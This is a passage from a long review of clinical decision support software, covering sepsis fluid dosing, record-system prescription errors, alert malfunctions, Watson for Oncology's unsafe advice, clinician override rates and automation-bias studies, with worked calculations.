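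A weak heart or failing kidneys may not cope with two litres of fluid, and the excess can collect in the lungs. Some of the best evidence for caution comes from CLOVERS, a US trial of 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis. Doctors gave one group more fluid and the other less fluid and earlier drugs to raise blood pressure. Overall death rates were similar, at 14.9% with more fluid and 14.0% with less. But Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, looked separately at the 196 patients whose kidneys were failing. Among them, 39.4% of those given more fluid died, compared with 21.7% of those given less.

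That is a large difference, but Jorda and colleagues chose the subgroup after the trial had ended and present the result as a hypothesis to test. The group that got more fluid included 16 patients with cancer that had spread, compared with four in the other group, though the difference in deaths remained after the team adjusted for this. These patients had already received an average of about 1.85 litres before the trial assigned them to a group, which is the full recommended dose for someone weighing 62 kilograms, so the trial mostly tested how much to give afterwards.

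For heart failure, the studies conflict. Ward, Acharya and Loschner (2026), in *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, review them.

| Patients with sepsis and heart failure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Patients at one hospital (2021) | Deaths were 12% lower for each extra 250 millilitres in the first six hours |
| Four studies pooled (2023) | Patients who got less than the full dose died more often in hospital |
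| Patients without excess fluid on arrival (2024) | The more fluid patients got, the more often they died or went to a hospice |
| Patients whose heart failure had suddenly worsened (2024) | Patients did best with 10–15 millilitres per kilogram, and more than 20 meant more use of breathing tubes |

The first result comes from *Fluid resuscitation and outcomes in heart failure patients with severe sepsis* (Acharya, Patel and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author also co-wrote the review. In studies like this one, doctors decide how much fluid each patient gets. If they give little fluid to patients who already look close to death, low volumes will seem deadly, and if they keep giving more to patients who are not responding, high volumes will seem deadly too.

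*The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* cites many studies in which patients with heart or kidney failure did no worse than other patients after the full dose. This is reassuring, but a doctor choosing a dose needs to know whether these patients would do better with less. Comparing them with other patients who received the full dose doesn't show that.

In the US, a quality measure called SEP-1 adds pressure to give the full volume. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) explain that missing any one of its timed steps can make the whole case count as a failure. Hospitals pass in about 49% of cases on average. Nguyen and colleagues fear the measure pushes doctors to give a fixed volume to patients whose hearts and lungs have little reserve.

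The guideline itself is less rigid. The 2026 version adds a remark that doctors should consider the patient's characteristics when they choose the first volume. An execution engine cannot run that remark any more than it can run "take into account comorbidities", so a programmer may well encode the 30 millilitres and drop the rest, which would make the plan stricter than the guideline. Ward and colleagues suggest starting fluid at once and examining the patient for signs of overload during the infusion, which a program could handle better.

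### A prescription that one system could not see

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has been replacing its old record system hospital by hospital, so some patients have entries in both the old and new systems. *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024), testimony to a committee of Congress, describes what happened to one such patient, who had adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones the body needs to cope with illness and stress, and depended on the steroid prednisone.

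1. A clinician at a site with the new system prescribed prednisone.
2. The prescription did not appear in the old system.
3. A pharmacist at a site with the old system checked the patient's drugs four days before the patient entered a residential treatment programme. The latest prednisone entry appeared to have ended at least three months earlier.
4. A nurse practitioner checked again on admission, but the patient, who had a brain injury, was unsure of the full list. The admission orders left out prednisone.
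5. On the fifth day the patient began to behave strangely and asked for prednisone. A nurse replied that it was not on the list.
6. The patient found the active prescription on a mobile phone and had to go to an emergency room.

Two professionals checked the list, and both checks failed because they used the same incomplete record. The patient had the right information but could not prove it at first. A plan that treats "no current prescription in this system" as "does not take the drug" will cause this mistake every time. For a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, a safer rule would require someone to confirm with the prescriber that treatment had ended.

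*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's inspector general, traces a related failure of automatic safety checks to a coding error that attached wrong identifiers to drugs sent by mail order. The old system uses these identifiers to check a new prescription against a patient's other drugs and allergies. With the wrong identifiers, it could miss a dangerous combination or warn about a drug the patient was not taking.

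Staff discovered the error in March 2023, but the wrong identifiers dated back to October 2020. The developers had tested whether data left the new system correctly, but nobody had tested whether clinicians using the old system saw the correct data. A software patch fixed new prescriptions within a week. Officials left the old entries, which concerned about 120,000 patients, to expire over the following year. They did not know whether anyone had been harmed. In February 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation to correct the data.

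### Rules that stop working

A rule can also fail when the patient's record is complete. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The first concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often makes the thyroid gland underactive. The hospital's software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for a year and had not been tested in the past year.

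In November 2009, someone changed amiodarone's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the rule continued to check for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders still appeared. New patients would not have had a reminder in the first year anyway. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped the drug and patients with the new code started it. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the software to other researchers when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the error the next day.

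The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared and looked for odd patterns.

| Reminder | Cause of the fault | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | A new drug code | More than three years | 9,774 missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Extra conditions on sex and smoking, apparently added by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missing |
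| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | A failed drug classification service | 19 days | 69,592 extra |

These are counts of reminders, and one patient can account for many. Wright and colleagues did not measure harm. The likely harm from the first fault is an undetected underactive thyroid. The likely harm from the second is undetected lead poisoning in a child whose doctor forgot the test, which Massachusetts law requires.

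Faults that added reminders lasted days or weeks because doctors complained about them. During the upgrade, for example, the software recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Faults that removed reminders lasted for years, since a busy doctor rarely notices a missing reminder. Yet hospitals rely mainly on complaints to find faults. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered the team's survey, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every fault before it reached users. The survey was small and went to a professional mailing list, so it cannot show how common such faults are nationally.

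Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across several organisations and record systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases of false or missing alerts that arose from the codes for how a patient takes a drug.

Formal verification would not have found the amiodarone fault. The rule's logic was sound throughout, and a proof about patients with code 40 would have stayed valid while fewer and fewer patients had that code. Counting reminders is a better safeguard. The lead test reminder should have appeared about 208 times a day, so even a crude monitor would have detected when it stopped. The slow decline of the amiodarone reminder is harder to detect, and retesting every rule that uses a code whenever someone changes the code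 would help more with that fault.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. In 2018 the news site STAT obtained slides from an IBM executive's 2017 presentation. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), the slides describe a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended a treatment whose label carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Following the advice could have made the bleeding worse.

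The man was probably not a real patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer centre that helped train the software, said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from IBM's own testing. Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed. But doctors who used the product complained that it often recommended treatments that did not suit their patients. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital could not use it for most cases.

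According to the slides, much of the problem came from how Watson was trained. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes STAT's finding that Watson learned from a small number of invented cases, and that its advice was based on the views of a few specialists for each cancer rather than on guidelines or evidence. Those cases may not have included a patient with both lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the reporting does not establish that this caused the error.

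Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases by saying that old records reflect old standards of care. This is a fair point, because software trained on past decisions may recommend treatments that doctors have abandoned. But invented cases contain only the complications their writers think of, which was also a weakness of the simulated Hodgkin's patients. Whether the training cases were real or invented, separately checking each recommendation against the drug's label would have caught this error, even without knowing how Watson produced the recommendation.

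IBM replied that it had released 11 updates in a year and that 230 hospitals used its cancer and genomics products. In 2022 it sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Accepting every exception

After cases like these, a designer might let doctors depart from the plan whenever they name an exception. In sepsis care, that could lead to deaths. In a survey cited in *An Evaluation of the Use of Aggressive Fluid Resuscitation*, 39% of practitioners gave less fluid to patients with heart failure. If the studies that favour the full dose are right, some of those patients died because they received less. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a large study of Medicare patients, which found that patients whose care met SEP-1 were less likely to die within 30 days. However, patients with complicated illness may be both harder to treat according to the measure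 and more likely to die.

Whether an exception is safe depends largely on how precisely the plan defines it. Suppose that 100 patients with sepsis have a history of heart failure, and 20 of them have fluid overload when they arrive. A plan that exempts anyone with a history of heart failure protects those 20 but withholds fluid from 80 others who may need it. Exempting only patients with fluid overload on arrival protects the same 20 and allows the other 80 to receive fluid. Ward and colleagues similarly distinguish a history of heart failure from heart failure that has suddenly worsened.

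### How strongly software should enforce a rule

Designers can make it easier or harder for a doctor to depart from a plan.

| Level | What the doctor must do to depart | Suits rules with | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Close or ignore the message | Many exceptions or weak evidence | Doctors ignore good advice too |
| Required reason | Choose or type a reason | Common exceptions that a doctor can name | Doctors enter whatever reason works |
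| Second approval | Persuade a colleague, such as a pharmacist | Rare exceptions and serious harm | Delay if the colleague is busy |
| Full block | Nothing is possible | No legitimate exceptions | Any exception that nobody foresaw |

The Pennsylvania block required a reason and a second approval. The software accepted pneumonia as a reason without asking a pharmacist, which left an obvious loophole, but clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts. The trial compared the block with phone calls, not with a soft alert, so we cannot tell from it whether a milder measure would have prevented most of the same prescriptions without the delays. Hospitals consider blocks because clinicians tend to ignore most pop-up alerts, but even this block worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective.

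A simple calculation helps in choosing a level. Let *q* be the share of stopped orders that were justified, *H* the harm avoided by stopping an unjustified order, and *D* the harm of delaying a justified one. Stopping orders does more good than harm if

(1 − *q*) × *H* > *q* × *D*, which means *q* < *H* / (*H* + *D*).

If a bad prescription does four times as much harm as a delay, a block is worthwhile as long as fewer than 80% of the stopped orders are justified. If the two harms are equal, the limit is 50%. A pharmacist who answers within minutes reduces the harm from delay (*D*), so a hospital can use a stricter rule when someone is always available to lift the block.

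The calculation assumes that the rule and the data are correct. When Brigham's classification service failed, the software advised doctors to start drugs such as aspirin in heart patients who were already taking them. Doctors could ignore that advice, and many complained about it. If the software had blocked all other orders until the doctor added aspirin, the same fault would have delayed treatment or given some patients a double dose during the 19 days it took to repair.

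## How often clinicians reject recommendations, and how often they are right

The doctors at Brigham who ignored the faulty advice to start aspirin were right. Each refusal was still an override, a clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation or alert. A high override rate can mean that doctors are careless or swamped with alerts, but it can also mean that the advice is bad or that the doctors have facts the software lacks.

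### Four out of five drug alerts

Most research on overrides concerns warnings that two drugs interact. Clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings, according to a pooled estimate by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Estimates of how many overrides were inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

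The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop paying attention to the relevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit. This explanation is plausible, but few researchers have measured alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

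An override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors override alerts out of fatigue or good judgement. In each of the two hypothetical hospitals below, doctors see 1,000 alerts and override 80% of them.

| | Hospital A: bad alerts | Hospital B: careless doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong alerts | 800 | 200 |
| Correct alerts overridden | 0 | 640 |
| Wrong alerts overridden | 800 | 160 |
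| **Override rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Overrides that were mistakes | 0% | 80% |

Doctors at hospital A make no mistakes. At hospital B they reject four alerts in five without regard to content. If *g* is the share of alerts that are correct, *a* the share of correct alerts that doctors override, and *b* the share of wrong ones, then

override rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*.

The right remedy depends on all three unknowns, which one measured number cannot determine. Hospital A should remove most of its alerts, but doing the same at hospital B would mostly remove good advice.

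Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. If doctors had simply been worn out, they would probably have overridden every type of alert at a similar rate. They seem instead to have distinguished between types of alert but underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, stating the severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

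Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue directly by recording how often clinicians respond appropriately at the start, then looking for a lasting fall that other causes do not explain. Nobody has validated this measure yet. Someone has to judge whether the responses were appropriate, which takes the most work, and the measure would miss a hospital whose doctors ignored the alerts from the first day.

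### Who overrides, and for which patients

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, but the rate depended heavily on who saw the alert and what the patient had taken before.

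| Group | Share of alerts overridden |
|---|---|
| Emergency staff | 4% |
| Hospital inpatient staff | 14% |
| Family and internal medicine | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 57% |
| Patient had not taken such a drug before | 4% |
| Patient had taken such a drug before | 60% |

The last two rows probably explain much of the rest, since many rheumatology patients have taken these painkillers for years. A doctor may reason that a patient who has tolerated a drug for that long can continue. Past tolerance is evidence about the individual patient, but these drugs can cause a bleeding ulcer after years without trouble. Some of the doctors may have been renewing a prescription out of habit.

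Two other figures are evidence against the idea that they clicked without reading. They overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown, compared with 39% for those with a milder form, and their yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no steady rise.

Sometimes overriding an alert is the only sensible response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists an alert that asks hospital staff to verify the drugs a patient was taking at home, but that also appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Another alert appears if a physician starts the drug review before the pharmacist has finished. It would be a mistake to count these overrides as failures of judgement or to train doctors to comply with the alerts.

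### Overrides that postpone a decision

Clinicians who don't follow a recommendation may be postponing it rather than rejecting it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that primary care physicians overrode 742 (59.6%) of 1,243 alerts about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, and asked for a reminder at the next visit in another 182 cases.

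| Reason for the override | Number |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

The top three reasons account for 650 of the 742 overrides, or 88%, and none is a disagreement with the recommendation. Repeating a blood pressure measurement is often good practice, because stress or a badly fitted cuff may have caused a single high reading. The software treats the first reading as final, so it records a doctor who rechecks it as having rejected the advice.

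But a doctor who picks "will repeat the measurement" may never do so. O'Sullivan and colleagues note the same weakness in drug alerts, where doctors commonly give "Will monitor" as their reason for an override. Researchers cannot tell from such an answer whether the doctor thought about the warning or chose the quickest way to dismiss it. The 98 comments physicians typed into the kidney alert were more informative. Common themes were that another doctor was responsible for the treatment, the patient could not tolerate the drug, the physician disagreed with the advice, and the alert disrupted the visit.

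### When colleagues judged the reasons

Checking whether doctors' reasons are sound requires someone to read the records, as Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago did in 2008. They added a tool to the record system that let physicians enter a medical reason for not following a reminder, and a panel of peers judged the reasons. The reminders covered 16 quality measures for long-term diseases and preventive care.

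Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a study in which physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months, 36 of them without any medical reason. A panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

That average combines kinds of care with different results. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* gives enough of the counts to calculate the share that was appropriate in each.

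| Area | Inappropriate | Uncertain | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive services | 2 | 0 | 99% |
| Heart failure | 0 | 2 | about 98% |
| Coronary heart disease | 7 | 10 | about 83% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 8 | about 81% |

More than half of the exceptions concerned preventive services, where the reason is often easy to verify. For example, screening for cancer in an organ makes no sense if the patient has had that organ removed. Excluding preventive services lowers the share of appropriate exceptions from 94% to 87%. For diabetes, the panel accepted about four in five reasons, and this figure is more relevant to complex treatment plans.

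In 78 of the 650 cases (12%), the physician reported that the patient did not have the diagnosis that had triggered the reminder. These physicians were correcting the record, much as the patient with the missing prednisone prescription tried to do, rather than departing from the guideline.

The study is good evidence that most of the reasons doctors record for departing from recommendations are sound. It is weaker evidence about departures in general, because the sample did not include physicians who ignored a reminder without recording a reason, and those departures may well include more oversights. The answers also had no financial consequences, and the share of sound reasons might drop if recording an exception raised a doctor's pay by removing a difficult patient from the statistics.

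A larger study, by Karen Kmetik of the American Medical Association and colleagues, examined the records of 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease in five practices. Only 3.5% of patients for whom a drug was recommended had a recorded exception. As HealthExec's *AIM* reports, the exceptions were usually valid, but physicians frequently prescribed the drug anyway. They may have judged that an old, mild reaction mattered less than preventing a heart attack, or overlooked the exception. A program that withheld a drug whenever the record listed an exception would be stricter than these doctors.

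The 3.5% is far below the 80% for drug alerts partly because the two figures measure different things. The 3.5% is the share of patients with a recorded reason against a well-tested treatment, while the 80% is the share of warnings that doctors dismissed for any reason, counting repeats of the same warning.

Doctors also cite the individual patient most often when they explain why they depart from guidelines. In *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, a survey about 16 recommendations, general practitioners cited poor fit with their patients 25.2% of the time on average, and between 11.0% and 45.9% depending on the recommendation. They cited habit or lack of motivation 16.9% of the time, and not knowing the recommendation only 9.0%. It is easier to call a patient unusual than to admit to habit, so the true gap between those two reasons may be smaller. Still, a reminder that repeats the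 guideline does not help a doctor who already knows it and thinks it does not fit the patient.

### Requiring doctors to explain

The atrial fibrillation program that Arts and colleagues built was part of a trial designed to test whether asking for a reason changes what doctors do. The protocol assigns Dutch general practitioners to three groups:

- doctors who see no messages;
- doctors who can ignore a message freely;
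- doctors who can ignore a message only after choosing a reason from a list or typing one.

A doctor in the third group who tries to close the record without answering gets another request. The team assigned doctors who share patients to the same group, usually two or three at a time, because otherwise a doctor in the first group might read notes prompted by a colleague's messages. The team planned to start with 35 doctors in Amsterdam and needed about 500 patients.

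Arts and colleagues expected messages alone to raise adherence from about 50% by 10 percentage points, and by 20 if doctors also had to give a reason for not following the advice. Requiring a reason could raise adherence in two ways. A doctor who starts to type a reason may realise that it is a poor one and change the treatment, which is an improvement. Or the doctor may follow the advice because that takes less effort than explaining, even though the patient is a true exception, which raises adherence without improving care.

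The protocol therefore includes a committee to judge the reasons and contact doctors when necessary. This is the right safeguard, but the committee is less independent than the protocol describes, because three of the protocol's six authors sit on it. The team expected valid reasons to fall into three groups: the patient's preference, doubt about the diagnosis, and circumstances such as a specialist having prescribed the current drug. The third group matches the comments on the kidney alert, where physicians also pointed to a colleague's responsibility. None of the three would appear in a list of contraindications, so encoding the guideline's medical content better would not remove them.

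### Advice that doctors never open

Clinicians have to respond to an alert, even if only by clicking to close it. Many newer tools give advice only when asked, so a clinician who does not want the advice never opens it, and the log contains no override. If clinicians consult such a tool for 30% of patients and accept 90% of the advice they read (invented figures), the acceptance rate is high, but the advice affects the care of only 27% of patients.

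Clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya had to press a button to get comments from the language model. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed 258,106 visits from February to October 2024 and interviewed staff. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits, and clinicians grew more confident in it. They came to prefer a short summary to the long version, which suggests that they were fitting the tool into busy days.

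By September, one clinic used the tool in 80.6% of consultations and another in 40.7%, according to Agweyu and colleagues. All the clinics had the same software, so the gap must come from the patients, the staff or the way each clinic was run.

Clinicians mostly pressed the button for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but a case can also look familiar because the clinician has not noticed an exception. A clinician who does not press the button could miss a problem like the child's long-standing constipation, which the cough distracted from. Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for designs that do not depend on the clinician asking, since overconfident clinicians will ask too rarely. An automatic message would reach those cases, but it would also interrupt clinicians more often and perhaps lead them to override more alerts out of habit.

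Clinicians' ratings of advice are a poor guide to how they use it. They rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Yet in the physicians' review of the same tool, clinicians had not used most of the helpful advice. A positive rating may mean little more than that the clinician found the answer reasonable.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models. The trial involved 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, one with the system and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift.

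Suppose a doctor opens the system for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If those odds are multiplied by 0.72 each hour, after four hours they are 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40, or about 29% of patients. After eight hours they are about 0.11, or 10%.

Yesil attributes the decline to tired doctors trying to maintain their speed. That fits the hourly pattern, but doctors near the end of a shift may also have different work, such as handing over patients they have already assessed. The decline over four weeks could partly be the novelty wearing off. The odds that doctors used the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept using it for tasks where it was worth the effort. If fatigue is the main cause of the decline, doctors use the system least when they are most likely to forget something.

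### Doctors who treat complex multimorbidity

When a patient has many diseases, the choice is often more complicated than whether to follow or reject a recommendation. Jones and Reeve (2018), in *Factors influencing the use of clinical guidelines by general practitioners*, interviewed 14 doctors who provide Aboriginal health care in Central Australia, where more than 60% of Aboriginal people over 50 have several long-term conditions. The doctors work from a regional manual of treatment protocols, which their employers expect them to use. One doctor pointed out that using it was in the job description.

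Nearly all of the clinicians said they had to tailor the protocols to the patient. This required knowing the patient's history, but staff turnover was high and patients often saw whoever was free. One doctor estimated that it took about an hour to piece together the history of someone with a long-term illness. The record systems were so poorly organized that important facts were hard to find. Adapting a protocol was therefore hard for a doctor who didn't already know the patient, even with the whole record available.

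The clinics' software also offered templates based on the manual. The doctors found these too prescriptive to adjust to a particular visit, and several complained that the templates did not match the manual. Still, most said that the templates and automatic reminders had replaced the manual in practice. One admitted to not knowing what was in the manual's chapter on chronic disease, because "I just follow what's on the screen".

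Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. But the finding gives some reason to doubt that an experienced doctor will notice when the encoded version of a guideline leaves something out, because a doctor who reads the guideline only through the software can't compare it with the original.

### Putting the reasons to use

Persell's team thought that recording clinicians' reasons for rejecting a recommendation could make later advice more accurate and show colleagues why a patient's care departs from the guideline. The correction needed depends on the reason.

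| Reason the doctor gives | Repair |
|---|---|
| The patient does not have this diagnosis | Correct the record |
| The patient cannot tolerate the drug | Store the intolerance as a code that the rule checks |
| Another doctor manages this treatment | Send the message to that doctor |
| The reading needs repeating | Ask for a second reading first, and follow up if none arrives |
| A mistaken belief about the treatment | Explain the evidence to the doctor |

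Most of these repairs change the data or the rule. Only the last, giving physicians feedback, tries to change their decisions, and it had some effect in Chicago. Of 19 decisions that the panel judged inappropriate, physicians changed eight after hearing from the panel. They also changed two of 12 uncertain decisions that received feedback.

Each change in care took 65 reviews, or nearly five and a half hours of a reviewer's time at up to five minutes a review. Persell and colleagues suggest dropping the review where doctors rarely err. Leaving out preventive services would have cut the panel's work on medical exceptions by 55% and missed only two of the 19 inappropriate exceptions. Reports of a wrong diagnosis could go to whoever maintains the record, without panel review.

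New rules based on clinicians' frequent reasons for rejecting recommendations need checking before use, although letting the software add them by itself would take even less work. The Granada group recognised the same need for clinicians' changes to a plan. In diabetes, the panel judged 11% of the recorded reasons inappropriate and could not decide about another 9%.

If nobody reads the reasons doctors give for dismissing an alert, the same alert returns at the next visit for a patient who still does not have the diagnosis. The doctor has to dismiss it again and soon learns that the system accepts any answer. The log fills with entries like "will monitor", and a reviewer can no longer tell the sound reasons from the careless ones.

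## How often clinicians accept wrong recommendations

Doctors can also be too willing to follow software's recommendations. In Kenya, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations from GPT-4o reached the clinicians' final notes. The tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence contradicts it is called automation bias. It matters here because nearly every system covered so far leaves the last check to a clinician.

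The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared). A doctor who accepts the swap of warfarin for aspirin in the Turin patient makes an error of commission. A doctor in Boston who forgot a thyroid test because the amiodarone reminder had stopped appearing made an error of omission. Experiments mostly study errors of commission, perhaps because giving people bad advice is easier than measuring what they do when advice is missing.

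### How researchers measure automation bias

A good experiment gives the same cases to three groups of clinicians. One group gets no advice, one gets correct advice and one gets wrong advice. Suppose they make the right decision in 75%, 90% and 55% of cases respectively (invented figures). Correct advice then adds 15 percentage points and wrong advice costs 20. If the system is wrong in a share *w* of cases, the average gain from using it is

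(1 − *w*) × 15 − *w* × 20,

which is positive as long as *w* is below about 43%. A system can therefore mislead its users badly when it errs and still improve their decisions on average. But if it is wrong more often about unusual patients, as one would expect, it may help typical patients and harm the exceptions.

This calculation needs the group without advice. Comparing only correct with wrong advice would show a gap of 35 points, which combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice.

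*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports an experiment in which volunteers classified tissue samples, either alone or with recommendations from software. The software's recommendation was wrong for ten of the samples. People who saw the recommendations misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for people working alone. The difference was a little over half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.586).

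AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, this time with clinicians. Working alone, they were right 73% of the time about whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's illness. Help from an AI model raised this to 75.9% or 77.4%, and systematically biased predictions lowered it. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way.

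Correct advice had a much larger effect in a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review that cites the study, reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what clinicians achieved alone. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because probability could rise tenfold only if clinicians working alone were right at most 10% of the time. If it does refer to odds, a clinician who is right 75% of the time alone would be right about 97% of the time with correct advice.

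Hospitals usually have only a log of how often clinicians accepted the advice, and an acceptance rate has the same weakness as an override rate. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies measuring trust, acceptance or reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to a clinician.

### Physicians who kept believing a false label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would stop trusting a wrong classification after seeing how patients fared. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed data from 223 of them, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. (The simulated study above happens to have the same number of participants but is separate.) Each physician went through these steps:

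1. Read that an AI had classified patients with a fictitious illness, "Lyndsay syndrome", as highly sensitive to a new drug or as having low sensitivity.
2. See 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, and decide whether to give each one the drug.
3. Learn immediately whether that patient recovered.
4. After the last patient, rate how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100.

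The labels did not predict recovery, because patients in both groups had the same chance of recovering. The drug was moderately effective in one experiment and had no effect in the other.

| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
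| **Effect of the label on treatment (*d*)** | **0.91** | **0.95** |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| **Effect of the label on the rating (*d*)** | **0.70** | **0.69** |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Here *d* is the average gap between the two labels divided by how much that gap varied among physicians. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

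With the working drug, the false label would keep some patients from recovering. At the average treatment rates, about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 19 if physicians had treated them as often as the other group. Physicians made a different mistake with the useless drug, rating it moderately effective even in the patients labeled "low sensitivity."

Physicians in the useless-drug experiment could see evidence against the labels on the screen. A typical physician treated 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. Comparing these rates would have shown that the drug did nothing. However, it is easy to remember the patients who got the drug and recovered, and to forget to ask how many would have recovered anyway.

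Physicians who gave the useless drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients tended to rate it higher (a correlation of 0.57), presumably because they saw more recoveries after treatment. Experience with a recommendation can therefore make doctors more confident in it even when that experience is not a fair test.

A "low sensitivity" label marks the patient as an exception to the usual treatment. When the label is wrong, the doctor departs from a plan that would have helped. The doctor also loses some of the evidence that the label is wrong, because an untreated patient can't show that the treatment works. Doctors in a real clinic would find the error harder to spot, since they may see a few such patients a year instead of 60 in one sitting, and outcomes may take months to appear.

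These results should be interpreted cautiously because the physicians had no knowledge of the disease and no information about the patients except the label, whereas in practice a doctor would also have the patient's history and other test results. It was therefore sensible to follow the label at first. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to a system they assumed somebody had validated. That justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

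Neither experiment had a group without labels, so they cannot show how much of the belief in the useless drug came from the AI. People tend to overrate ineffective treatments when most patients get better anyway. The effect may not be specific to AI. In 2025, the same team found a similar pattern among members of the public in a study that did not attribute the classification to an AI.

Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this AI reliable, to follow the labels more closely. In the experiment with the working drug, neither attitude had a significant effect on treatment. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could not stop wrong recommendations from being accepted by assigning its sceptics to check the software.

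### Flawed advice from a language model

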